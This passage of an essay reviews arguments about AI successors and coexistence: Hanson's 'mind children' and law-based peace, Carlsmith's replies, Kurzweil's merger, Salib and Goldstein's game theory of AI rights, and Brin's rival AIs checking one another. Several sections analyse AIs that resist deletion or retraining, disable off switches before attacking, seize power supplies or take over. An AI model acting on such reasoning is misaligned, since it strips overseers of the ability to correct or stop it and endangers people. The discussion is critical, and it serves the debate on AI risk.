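The evolutionary part of this argument is weak. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, argues that Hanson conflates genes with memes (units of culture). One of Hanson's own readers tested the argument by imagining a species in which some members adopt infants at random from the whole population and raise them. These members have more "descendants" than their neighbours, but selection does not favour the habit, because the infants do not carry the genes behind it.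 Hanson can reply that adopted children do inherit their parents' culture, but he still has to explain why anyone should want what selection favours, when people who use contraception plainly don't. He anticipated this objection and answered that few moral thinkers recommend acting on a raw fear of strangers either. That may be true, but it is an ethical argument that does not depend on evolution.

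Another reader asked whether he would support these mind children only if they actually inherited things like humour, love and democracy. He has to say yes, because his definition makes them kin only through shared culture. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so it is easier to believe now than in 1988 that machines could inherit our culture. But a machine could understand friendship thoroughly without valuing it, just as a con artist can understand trust without valuing it.

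### Would our human descendants be any better?

Another of Hanson's arguments applies even if AIs turn out very unlike us. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that within a century or so technology and the economy will be changing more than fifty times faster. He concludes that even if nobody ever builds a superhuman AI, our descendants will have very different values from ours, which would make them "unaligned" in the jargon of AI safety.

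They may also arrive while we are still alive. At fifty times today's pace, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would now. Someone who was 40 when the acceleration began would, at 60, live in a world run by people whose morals were as foreign as those of a distant century.

Hanson then asks how this differs from a local explosion. He says that in a local explosion the AI's values change faster, which he thinks implausible, and that a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it has overtaken. The remaining difference is that AIs come from engineers, metal and mathematics rather than from parents and flesh, and he doubts that this can matter so much.

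Hanson thinks that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. In four decades among futurists, he has found that people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail, as he did in *The Age of Em*. They then become deeply uncomfortable, and usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction. Since chatbots arrived, they can no longer dismiss AI that way. Hanson believes that most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world if they had understood what was coming. He cites nuclear energy as a case where the public thought it could see the future vividly and, in effect, voted no.

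Hanson also sees prejudice in the fear of AI. In his other essay for Quillette, he uses "othering" to mean uniting against outsiders and refusing to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with them as group members do with each other. People do this when they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate. Hanson thinks people are doing it to AIs, partly because some are repelled by the idea of a metal mind and partly because they know so little about future AIs that they project their fears onto them. He observes that in recent centuries people have usually done better by trading with enemies than by trying to isolate or destroy them.

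This is a plausible account of the general public, but it fits the people who make the AI exception much less well. One of Hanson's readers said that he, his friends and Yudkowsky all welcome new technology in general and fear only superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's early campaign for a singularity supports this claim.

According to Hanania, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth and that the planet's future rulers will probably not resemble us much. Hanson also doesn't think a civilisation's culture can maintain itself. In an interview on The Trajectory, a podcast about "worthy successors" to humanity, he warned, according to the notes, that the present world order is losing its ability to adapt and will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one.

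### Prisco's grandchildren

Prisco accepts the succession more warmly than Hanson does. He refused to sign the call by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in spring 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. In *Let our mind children grow into their cosmic destiny*, he predicted that armies, corporations and criminals would continue their research in secret. He also said he would oppose a ban even if it could work, because today's chatbots are "mind children in embryo" and humans have a duty to help them grow up. He expects them to spread intelligence among the stars, and guesses that biological humans won't exist in a few million years.

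Prisco likes to quote the scientist James Lovelock, who wrote that humans are about to hand on the gift of knowing and should not be depressed about it, because they have played their part. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, calls this the "midwife proposal", since it gives humanity the job of delivering a superintelligence that will carry on the universe's work. Dorobantu criticises it on theological grounds. A simpler objection is that humanity, unlike a midwife, could not count on surviving the birth.

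In *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Mindplex, Prisco says that humanity will eventually give way to smarter successors, whom he thinks of as his grandchildren. He also agrees that "the sudden extinction of people like me shouldn't happen", and that nobody can impose values on beings much smarter than themselves. He thinks extinction is possible, but compares it to the possibility that a random shooter might kill him tomorrow, which won't stop him from going out.

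Going out is sensible because the chance of meeting a gunman is tiny. Prisco would stay at home if it were one in ten, and the dispute is over how large the risk from AI is. He believes the risk from AI is small because he thinks a real superintelligence would have a wider range of values than humans, with room for compassion. He has given up on instilling compassion in AI, so he has to hope that it comes with intelligence.

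After the January 2026 debate, Prisco wrote in Mindplex that people should treat AIs as conscious persons, and that both sides should trade and make concessions. He finds it encouraging that Kurzweil expects people to start treating AIs as conscious whether or not science can prove that they are. Prisco already says thank you and goodbye to his "AI friends" to put himself in the right frame of mind.

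### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answered Hanson in January 2024, in a series of essays called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He first rejects the charge of simple bigotry. People like Yudkowsky do not mind that AIs run on silicon, and they are generally willing to care about an AI's welfare if it can be happy or suffer. He also points out that some differences justify fear. If Bob enjoys murder and is gaining power, it is reasonable, and consistent with liberal tolerance, to protect your children and try to restrain him.

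As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's criticism, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both, and concludes that the extra fear is mere partiality towards one's own group. His criticism therefore depends on the facts, and if he is wrong about either point, there is a good reason for at least some of the extra fear.

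Hanson argues that AIs will resemble us because companies will design them for roles that humans now fill, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this claim needs more support, since an AI can fit into the economy without sharing the values of the people in it, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

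He takes value drift more seriously, though he suspects that Hanson exaggerates it. The ancient Greeks might be less horrified by us if they had time to think. Someone who explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong might persuade him, which would mean that Aristotle would have wanted slavery abolished had he understood more. Hanson can't make much use of this reply, because he denies that reasoning has done much to change values.

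Carlsmith points out that if Hanson is right, and human values will drift until our descendants build a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer human values as well as those of AIs. Hanson wants the argument to make people relax about AI, but it could just as easily make them worry more about how human values will change.

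Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not fill the future with people like themselves. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be just as glad that nobody stopped their creation. The better test is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection.

Inherited biology also gives us a reason to expect drift among humans to stay within limits. A child born today has much the same kind of brain as one born 50,000 years ago, so every generation starts again with a need for company, a dislike of pain and, usually, a capacity to love its own children. Cultures build very different moralities on top of these. An AI whose training went wrong has no such starting point, and may have learned only to produce whatever its trainers rewarded. Hanson noticed that most of the people who answered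 him expected even unaligned humans to share far more of their values than AIs would, and he complained that they could not really explain why. The brain that humans inherit is at least part of an explanation.

In his next essay, Carlsmith grants that Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort", which Carlsmith shares, about one generation trying to control what all later ones will care about. That discomfort is a reason to leave later generations room to change their minds, but not a reason for anyone to accept being killed.

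### Replacement without killing

Carlsmith separates getting a good future from not killing everyone, and most talk of AIs as "mind children" concerns only the first. Humans could die out without anyone dying early. If women had about one child each, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and 8.2 billion people would fall to about a million in 13 generations, or roughly 400 years. Machines could inherit the Earth as the last families died out. Many people would find that sad, but it would not wrong anyone in the way a massacre does.

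Moravec's two kinds of heredity, Hanson's kinship and Prisco's grandchildren are all reasons to accept an ending like this one, but not to accept a machine that kills everybody within a few years. People can be happy for their descendants to inherit from them without agreeing to be killed by them. Moravec's argument that AIs won't kill people relies on built-in laws, and Hanson's relies on gradual progress, monitoring and the legal protection of property. These arguments would be no weaker if AIs were complete strangers.

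Hanson's idea of drift makes this distinction less clear, because he expects centuries of change to happen within one lifetime. Older minds might then retire and live off their investments, but he admits this is far from assured. But the test is whether the newcomers leave the old people alone, and a fast change could still be peaceful.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend a permanent human monopoly either. In a footnote quoted in Prisco's review, they say that life from Earth, including superhuman artificial minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object to a successor that kills humanity and then does nothing of value with the stars. To persuade them, defenders of mind children have to show that these descendants will turn out well.

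### Kurzweil's merger

The idea of leaving biology behind has spread well beyond the old mailing lists. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He said they were lucky to have been born when they could upload their minds instead. People who could upload themselves would not need to think of machines as their heirs.

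Kurzweil has promised something similar since his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he describes the singularity as a time when technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human life irreversibly, and when people combine their brain power with that of their machines. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. Smith's review of it reports that Kurzweil expects people to extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of our thinking, into the cloud by the 2030s. He predicts that the result will be human in every way that counts. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his assurance that people will become funnier, sexier and better at music.

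Kurzweil recognizes that these technologies could be dangerous. According to Philosophy Now's review of *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the 2005 book describes a scenario in which bacteria-eating nanobots mutate, start eating every kind of cell and destroy the biosphere within weeks. Kurzweil trusts careful planning to prevent such accidents, and fears that heavy regulation would make governments more secretive and drive private work underground. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) acknowledges that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also carry one out.

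In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard quotes Kurzweil's admission that no purely technical defence against a hostile strong AI can work, because a greater intelligence will always get round measures that a lesser one devised. Hibbard thought a defence could work if it lay in how people designed the greater intelligence. He also noted that in October 2005 Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. He asked why Kurzweil would not accept equally strict controls on AI, which Hibbard considered far more dangerous.

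Merging with machines is Kurzweil's best available answer to the danger from AI, because if greater intelligence always wins, people can be safe only by having it themselves. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he puts the singularity at around 2045 and says that people will enhance their minds "quickly enough to adapt", which his whole plan depends on.

There are good reasons to doubt that people will merge with machines before AI reaches human level. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, a friendly reply to Kurzweil in the magazine The Futurist, predicted that AI would arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron, and chatbots have since arrived without such a scan. Kurzweil himself expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and people to connect their brains to the cloud some years later. Engineers can copy a program to a new machine in minutes, while anything put into a living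 brain needs surgery or something like it, and years of trials.

A brain also slows down whatever it is attached to. Suppose a share f of some mental task has to pass through the brain at its old speed, and a machine does the rest s times as fast as before. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If a tenth of the work stays in the brain, the merged person can be at most ten times as fast as an ordinary one, however good the machine becomes. An AI without a brain attached has no such limit, so the person must hand over more and more of the work to keep up. If the machine part starts out equal to the brain and doubles in power every year, then after ten years the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total. Nearly all of the thinking then happens in the machine, and the person is safe only if its goals match the person's, so engineers would still have to solve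 the alignment problem.

Moravec proposed getting around the brain's slowness by replacing it with a computer. In *The Universal Robot*, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, checks the program against the layer and then removes the layer. It repeats this until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. The patient can then turn a dial and think 10,000 times faster, so that a friend's five-second remark seems to last about 14 hours. The patient alters one thing after another to cope, and Moravec writes "That's life" when friends begin to complain that the result is more machine than human.

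Hanson thinks that minds copied in this way, which he calls ems, would remove many fears about AI, at least for people who regard ems as human. Moravec was less sure that a human origin would make anyone trustworthy. He thought converted humans might become "something seriously dangerous" because, unlike his robots, they would have no built-in laws. In *The Age of Robots* he proposed that anyone who wanted a radical conversion should give up their vote, pension and police protection, accept a severance payment and leave Earth permanently.

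In the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky was sceptical when others suggested that people might keep pace with AI by merging with it. MIRI proposes halting AI development while people upgrade their minds, whereas Kurzweil expects brains and machines to advance together. If machines advance faster than brains, people who hope to merge with them have their own reason to want AI development delayed.

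## Law instead of shared values: AIs as persons with rights and duties

People who do not think of AIs as their heirs or expect to merge with them might still live beside them as they live beside strangers now. Most people know little about what their neighbours want, but are safe because the neighbours obey the law. Hanson has argued since 2009 that law could also keep people safe from AIs, and that people worry too much about giving AIs the right values.

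His proposal challenges two of the claims behind the AI exception. If law can keep the peace between people and machines with quite different goals, a small error in an AI's values need not be fatal. People could also bargain with such a machine, though Yudkowsky thinks bargaining is hopeless once the machine can take them apart for raw material.

### Choosing a country to live in

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted them weak, short, stupid and easily killed, with no values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts were willing to accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed it was very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main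 point.

Hanson compared choosing robots to choosing a country when one has to emigrate. Emigrants want a place that has a use for their skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps theft and violence in check. They do not look for short, sickly inhabitants or choose a country by how its people answer a survey about values. Similarly, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be as capable as possible and to settle disputes by a law that both sides accept. He argued that if robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, people need not care much what robots want.

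Values still matter a little on this view. A hiker would prefer robots that don't crowd the trails, and might like robots that share their taste in food, because shops nearby would then sell more of it. Hanson also allowed that newcomers might vote to overturn the law or be unhappy enough to revolt, which are much bigger exceptions.

Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will have few skills to offer. Hanson compares them to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees live on what they own, so they mostly need the locals to respect property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves using the same laws that protect people, he expects humans to have a long and prosperous future. In a world that rich, their savings should be enough for them to live comfortably as onlookers.

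One reader asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. Hanson can reply that law also works on people who don't value it, because they fear its penalties, but this would apply to robots only if somebody could punish them.

### Paying for loyalty

Hanson developed the idea in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper on the singularity described an ideal in which people could prove that AIs, and every system those AIs built, would always have certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson objects that even attempting this would require very strict controls over all later generations. He prefers strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which let an older generation save for its later years and pay a younger one to preserve particular loyalties. For example, people might leave a fund that pays AIs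 each year that they keep human hospitals running.

The AIs could simply take the money. Hanson expects them to hesitate if enforcing such contracts is an old practice that applies to everyone, because breaking some contracts might lead to breaking others, and their own society would depend on contracts too.

A comment under the post describes how humans could lose everything without anyone breaking a contract. In its scenario, 100 trillion AIs vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. They subsidise everyone now alive who needs it, but newcomers must pay the market price. The commenter asks on what basis 10 billion humans could object. Hyperinflation would then wipe out the humans' savings, leaving them only what they could earn. Hanson's argument covers the general practice of keeping contracts, but the AIs in this scenario keep that practice and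 change the rules around it.

### The slavery charge

Some Extropians had a moral reason for wanting AIs to have legal standing. In September 2000 J. R. Molloy told the list that a robot would be his because he had bought it. Samantha Atkins replied that as the robot approached human intelligence, this argument would sound to it like the mouthings of a slave-holder. Eugene Leitl asked how anyone could own something significantly smarter than themselves. Molloy answered Atkins that people had bought and sold his intellectual output for most of his life. But unlike Molloy's robot, a worker who sells their output is not sold themselves and can usually resign.

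Simon McClenahan, another member of the list, thought in 2002 that if an AI might one day be able to revolt, it would be unethical to design and enforce a master-slave relationship. Long before, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had noticed a "slave paradox" in wanting machines to reason independently but pursue other people's goals. One later critic wanted to rename Friendly AI "slave AI", arguing that it had nothing to do with friendship or mutual benefit. Peter Mawhorter, writing on Wellesley College's computer science site, makes the same charge against anyone who promises that AGI will bring an economy of plenty. He argues that if people could create sentient beings, those beings would deserve the same rights as other sentient beings, and a life of servitude would deny them those rights.

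Yudkowsky replies that the critics have given the machine human feelings. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* quotes him calling robot rebellion a "silly" idea, because humans evolved their resentment of exploitation in tribal politics and an AI would have no such history. If he is right, a well-designed servant would have no resentment to motivate a revolt. But breeding people to enjoy slavery would still be terrible, and Yudkowsky's defenders need to explain why building such a machine is different.

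One possible reply to the charge of slavery is that the AI would not be a person. Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, told the Extropians that engineers would no more build a self-willed artificial person than a fighter jet that could refuel and reproduce like a bird. He expected AGI to extend human minds, much as existing software does, with people giving it tasks. This reply would work for the tools he had in mind, but it applies less well to the "highly autonomous systems" that OpenAI's charter defines as AGI.

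Others doubt that anyone could build a permanently willing servant. Clark (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argues that no mind can stay sane with a top goal it can never alter, because the goal might prove impossible or trap it in an endless loop. He thinks evolution gave humans boredom for this reason. He also sees no hope of ensuring that something much smarter than people will always put human wellbeing above its own. Clark grants that AI might cause extinction, and is left hoping that AIs will believe humans are conscious and so treat them better.

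### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans have a selfish reason to give AIs rights. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher, and unlike Hanson they think the danger of catastrophe is high. They say that banning dangerous AIs until researchers can make them safe might be wise, if it were feasible. Their proposal is meant for the case where companies build such AIs anyway.

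The argument concerns AIs that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with human ones, and are powerful enough that a fight with humanity would be risky for both sides. Under present law, such an AI is property. The company that owns it gains nothing from work it does towards its own goals, and will want to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI cannot reach its goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. Police and perhaps soldiers would then take the owner's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable anyone who might help the company.

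Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, "AIs" and "humans", who can each attack the other or leave it alone. The table's middle column gives the payoffs under present law, and the last column gives them if AIs had a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In that case, the humans' hostile move is to exploit the AIs by making them work almost entirely for human ends.

| Moves | No rights (AIs / humans) | Right not to be harmed (AIs / humans) |
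|---|---|---|
| Both hostile | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only AIs hostile | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only humans hostile | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 |
| Neither hostile | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Without rights, humans and an AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

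A right not to be harmed appears to prevent war only as long as humans exploit the AIs. The AIs put up with this because it gives them a payoff of 1,500, compared with 1,000 from a war. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would do best by attacking them.

The peace also depends on the exact figures. The AIs will fight unless their right gives them more than 1,000. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the AIs, and stopping invites an attack. The prize for a one-sided attack must therefore exceed 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if it is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right can work.

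They have a further objection that does not depend on the numbers. Such a right takes from humans whatever it gives to AIs, so the AIs have reason to expect humans to withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. Humans who also think the AIs are growing stronger are tempted to attack while they can still win. People have a poor record of continuing to treat other species kindly when doing so requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows.

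### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the private rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The right to make contracts is central. For example, an AI might offer a vaccine formula in return for computing time to use as it likes. Today anyone could cheat the AI in such a deal, and its owner could confiscate the proceeds. Both sides could trade safely if a court could make either one pay for breaking its promise.

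Contracts are of little use without the other two rights. Salib and Goldstein cite Portugal, where the Inquisition took the assets of its victims, many of them merchants. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, because a debtor might be imprisoned and never repay.

People and AIs could not keep the peace just by signing a contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to hear the case. Peace has to come from a long run of ordinary deals. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends the trading. A player who expects at least 1,667 more deals does better by keeping the peace, since those deals are worth 5,001 in total.

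The model leaves out the chance that trading will stop for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that players who valued later deals less than earlier ones would usually just need more of them. If each deal has a probability e of being the last, the expected total is 3/e, which exceeds 5,000 only when e is below 0.06 per cent. With one deal a day, that is roughly a 20 per cent chance per year that trading ends. Above that level, no number of possible future deals is enough. An AI that expected its maker to replace it within a year or two would therefore do better to attack, so the law would also have to protect AIs from routine replacement.

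The model also assumes that a victorious AI earns nothing more after the war. If it could make 2.9 per round alone, compared with 3 by trading, peace would leave it better off only after 50,000 rounds. If it could make 3 alone, peace would never leave it better off.

Trust remains a problem even when trade is worth more than war. If one side attacks, the other still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Just after the 1,667th deal, when trade has barely overtaken war, a player should attack if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is more than about one in a thousand. If it expects 5,000 deals, worth 15,000 in all, it should attack only if it thinks that chance is more than about 91 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a sacrifice that shows people mean to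 cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade has this effect on people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded together have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 summary of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as the reverse. But these groups needed roughly the same things to live, and none could have replaced another's work by copying itself.

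### People with nothing to sell

An AI could be better than people at every job and still hire them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in 30 minutes. She could earn $500 from legal work in that time, so she pays Betty, who is slower, $300 to do the return. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage, because although she is worse at the job, the other work she gives up to do it is worth less.

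An AI can copy itself, so it would probably run short of computer chips or energy rather than time. Suppose its only goal is to find prime numbers and it is short of chips. People do not need chips to live, so it might pay them to look after its machines while it uses the chips for mathematics. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to seize the power supply and leave humans to starve.

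Comparative advantage explains why a person might find work, but it does not guarantee a living wage, because an AI will never pay a person more than it would cost the AI to do the job itself. A person's food contains a little over two kilowatt-hours of energy a day. If an AI short of energy can do a day of that person's work with one kilowatt-hour, it will not offer enough to keep them fed.

Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from hiring people to grow as AIs become more capable, because an hour of an AI's computing time would then be worth more. But a more capable AI would also need less computing time to do the job itself, so the wage it is willing to pay rises only if the value of computing time grows faster than the time needed for the job shrinks.

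The model treats humanity as one player, so it gives little assurance to people who cannot work. A baby or a person with advanced dementia has no labor to sell to an AI. They might live on other people's earnings, or on land and shares, but Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in existing resources keeps the peace only until those resources have been traded. Hanson's retirees, who no longer have work to offer, depend entirely on the law continuing to protect their property.

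### Copies, votes and who enforces the law

An AI's ability to copy itself also makes it hard to say who holds the rights. A million identical copies might be a million persons or, if they share all their goals and act together, only one. Salib and Goldstein do not settle the question. If each copy counted as a person with a vote, an AI could win any election by buying computers to run more copies, which would make Hanson's worry about immigrants who vote much more serious. Counting all the copies as one person would avoid that problem, but that person could still own as much as a large country.

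Salib and Goldstein do not take a firm view on votes for AIs. AIs without votes might lose their property to heavy taxes, though non-citizens and foreign companies, which also can't vote, mostly keep theirs because governments want their trade. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. An AI under these rules could earn money and sue people, but the state would supervise its mind and decide whether it could reproduce, so the proposal only partly answers the slavery charge.

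To keep AIs from becoming too strong for the law, Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding them to buy weapons or political influence, or to make themselves more capable without human oversight. AIs that own property have something to lose, so a court can fine them or ban them from certain kinds of business. The penalty would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

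All of this requires that people can still catch and punish an AI. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the incentives with a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources, in which each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should accept any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But if the AIs have a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, they can expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and humans can get no more than about 2 per cent from a peaceful division.

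Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not protect people from AIs strong enough to win a war with almost no losses. They add that rights could make things worse if an AI used its earnings to become that strong during peacetime. To keep war damaging to AIs, they suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Both would let the weaker side threaten the stronger, and a capable AI would try to disable them before attacking.

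Hanson relies less on threats, because he thinks AIs would hesitate to damage a legal system that they use themselves. The Portuguese example partly supports him, since the persecution harmed trade well beyond its intended victims, but that harm did not stop the Inquisition. Courts can also protect one group's contracts but not another's, as they did in countries that kept slaves. If AIs could tell humans from machines at a glance, that difference would be an easy basis for excluding humans.

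### Would shared values be better?

A reader who largely agreed with Hanson pointed out that if people could get an AI that shared their values, it would be far better than one that merely traded with them. An AI that cared about people would help even those who had nothing to offer in return.

The same reader gave a good practical reason for preferring law. People can more easily check whether a cleverer mind has kept a simple rule than tell what it values or whether its surprising actions serve those values. Similarly, inspectors struggle to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and could hardly judge whether its policy on breaks was the best one by everybody's values. Those who say "we" should give an AI good values also tend to forget that nearly everyone would have to trust whoever built it.

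The argument works only while no single AI is stronger than the rest of society. The reader accepted that if one AI quickly came to control everything, its values would matter most. So Hanson's preference for law depends heavily on his earlier argument that no project will outgrow the world. If AIs as a group become much stronger than people, Hanson's retirees may still need the AIs to care about them.

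### The position in 2026

The law has so far moved away from rights for AIs. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", who could be responsible for damage they caused, but the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to own property, which would rule out Salib and Goldstein's plan in that state.

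*Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic announced on 8 October that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases, and the company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he expects models that learn in training that their welfare matters to be very hard to control.

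Anthropic's rule resembles the right not to be harmed in Salib and Goldstein's model, but it is weaker because it restricts users while leaving the company free to retrain or retire a model. By their reasoning, it would do little to prevent a conflict. The rule might still be right if there is a fair chance that the models can suffer, since it barely inconveniences users.

Suleyman's warning is plausible for an AI that would otherwise have no concern for its own future. Salib and Goldstein, however, write about AIs that already have their own goals. Such an AI has a reason to resist deletion, whatever its makers have told it about its welfare.

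## Many rival AIs as a check on each other

If people and machines share a law, someone has to catch the machines that break it, and people may be too slow to follow what a superhuman AI is doing. The astrophysicist and science-fiction novelist David Brin would give that job to other AIs. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he argues that people who fear AI should want more AIs, as long as these are independent and roughly equal, and have reasons to hold each other to account. Goertzel also wants to divide power, though chiefly among the people who own and run AI. Both think a single project in control would be more dangerous than many rivals.

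### Reciprocal accountability

Brin argues that for thousands of years, priests and philosophers told powerful people to behave well, and the worst of those people ignored them. Rulers also silenced their critics, which kept them ignorant of their own mistakes. Brin writes in *AI and consciousness* (2025) that everyone is deluded about something, but people seldom share the same delusions, so they can often see each other's errors. He thinks elites came under some control only in the last two centuries, in societies where rivals could expose and punish them. He calls this method reciprocal accountability and finds it in markets, democracy, science, courts and sport.

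Brin's favourite example is the lawyer, whom he regards as a very clever predator. Most people cannot outargue a good lawyer, but they can hire one of their own. He expects that no human institution will be able to check an advanced AI's reasoning quickly enough, so people will need AIs that attack each other's claims and explain the moral choices that remain.

He is not satisfied with today's competition between AI companies. In his contribution to *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), he compares AIs that belong to a few companies and governments to rival feudal castles. He wants each AI to have a separate identity that customers can check, and he wants AIs to earn electricity or memory by exposing their rivals' faults. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he writes that a powerful, well-behaved AI could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so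 that none became too big for the others to restrain. He admits that the splitting could be tricky and that some AIs will cheat.

People could have some influence even if they were weaker than the AIs, because competing AIs might want them as allies. If one bloc of AIs held 49 per cent of all power and its rival held 48 per cent, people with the remaining 3 per cent could decide which side won. If the blocs held 60 and 37 per cent, people's support would not change the outcome. Brin's plan therefore works only while the strongest AIs stay nearly equal, which depends on how close the leading laboratories remain to each other.

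Brin's history also poses a difficulty for his plan, because feudal lords were rivals too, and their constant fighting did little for their serfs. Brin himself says that modern societies restrained predators by giving power to their victims, who cared most about stopping them. In his plan, AIs do the watching, and the likely victims are people who can't follow what the AIs are doing. The rewards have to make AIs act as though they cared about harm to humans, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm. When a reader told Brin that competitive games need rules and referees, he agreed and said that politics exists to supply them.

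### Goertzel's open network

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel writes that stories of doom usually assume a single builder. He argues that an AGI is less likely to pursue one narrow, destructive goal if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it. He considers this approach technically safer as well as fairer, and compares it to open-source software, where anyone can read the code, so many people can find and fix faults. TWIML AI Podcast's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* reports that he would like AGI to spread as the internet or the free operating system Linux did.

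Goertzel runs the projects he recommends for this purpose. According to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, he heads SingularityNET, a network on which people develop and offer AI services, as well as TrueAGI, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260* introduces him as chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, which grew out of a merger of cryptocurrency projects.

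*The Path to Robust deAGI*, SoCal Linux Expo's announcement of a talk by Goertzel, describes his plan to combine his Hyperon system with a blockchain called ASI:Chain and community-owned computing clouds, so that no corporation or state can capture the result. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel argues that this kind of approach is the best way to avoid disaster. He stands to gain if people believe him, so his authority should count for little here. Turner (2026), in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*, describes another supporter of open AGI, a non-profit that funds it because it does not want a handful of corporations to control the future of intelligence.

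The comparison with open-source software fails because some users of an open AI don't want its faults fixed. A bank that runs Linux installs a security update because the flaw endangers the bank, but a terrorist who has downloaded an open AI will not install an update that stops it from helping with weapons. Once a developer has published a trained model, nobody can recall the copies. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can at least switch it off, unless someone has already stolen it.

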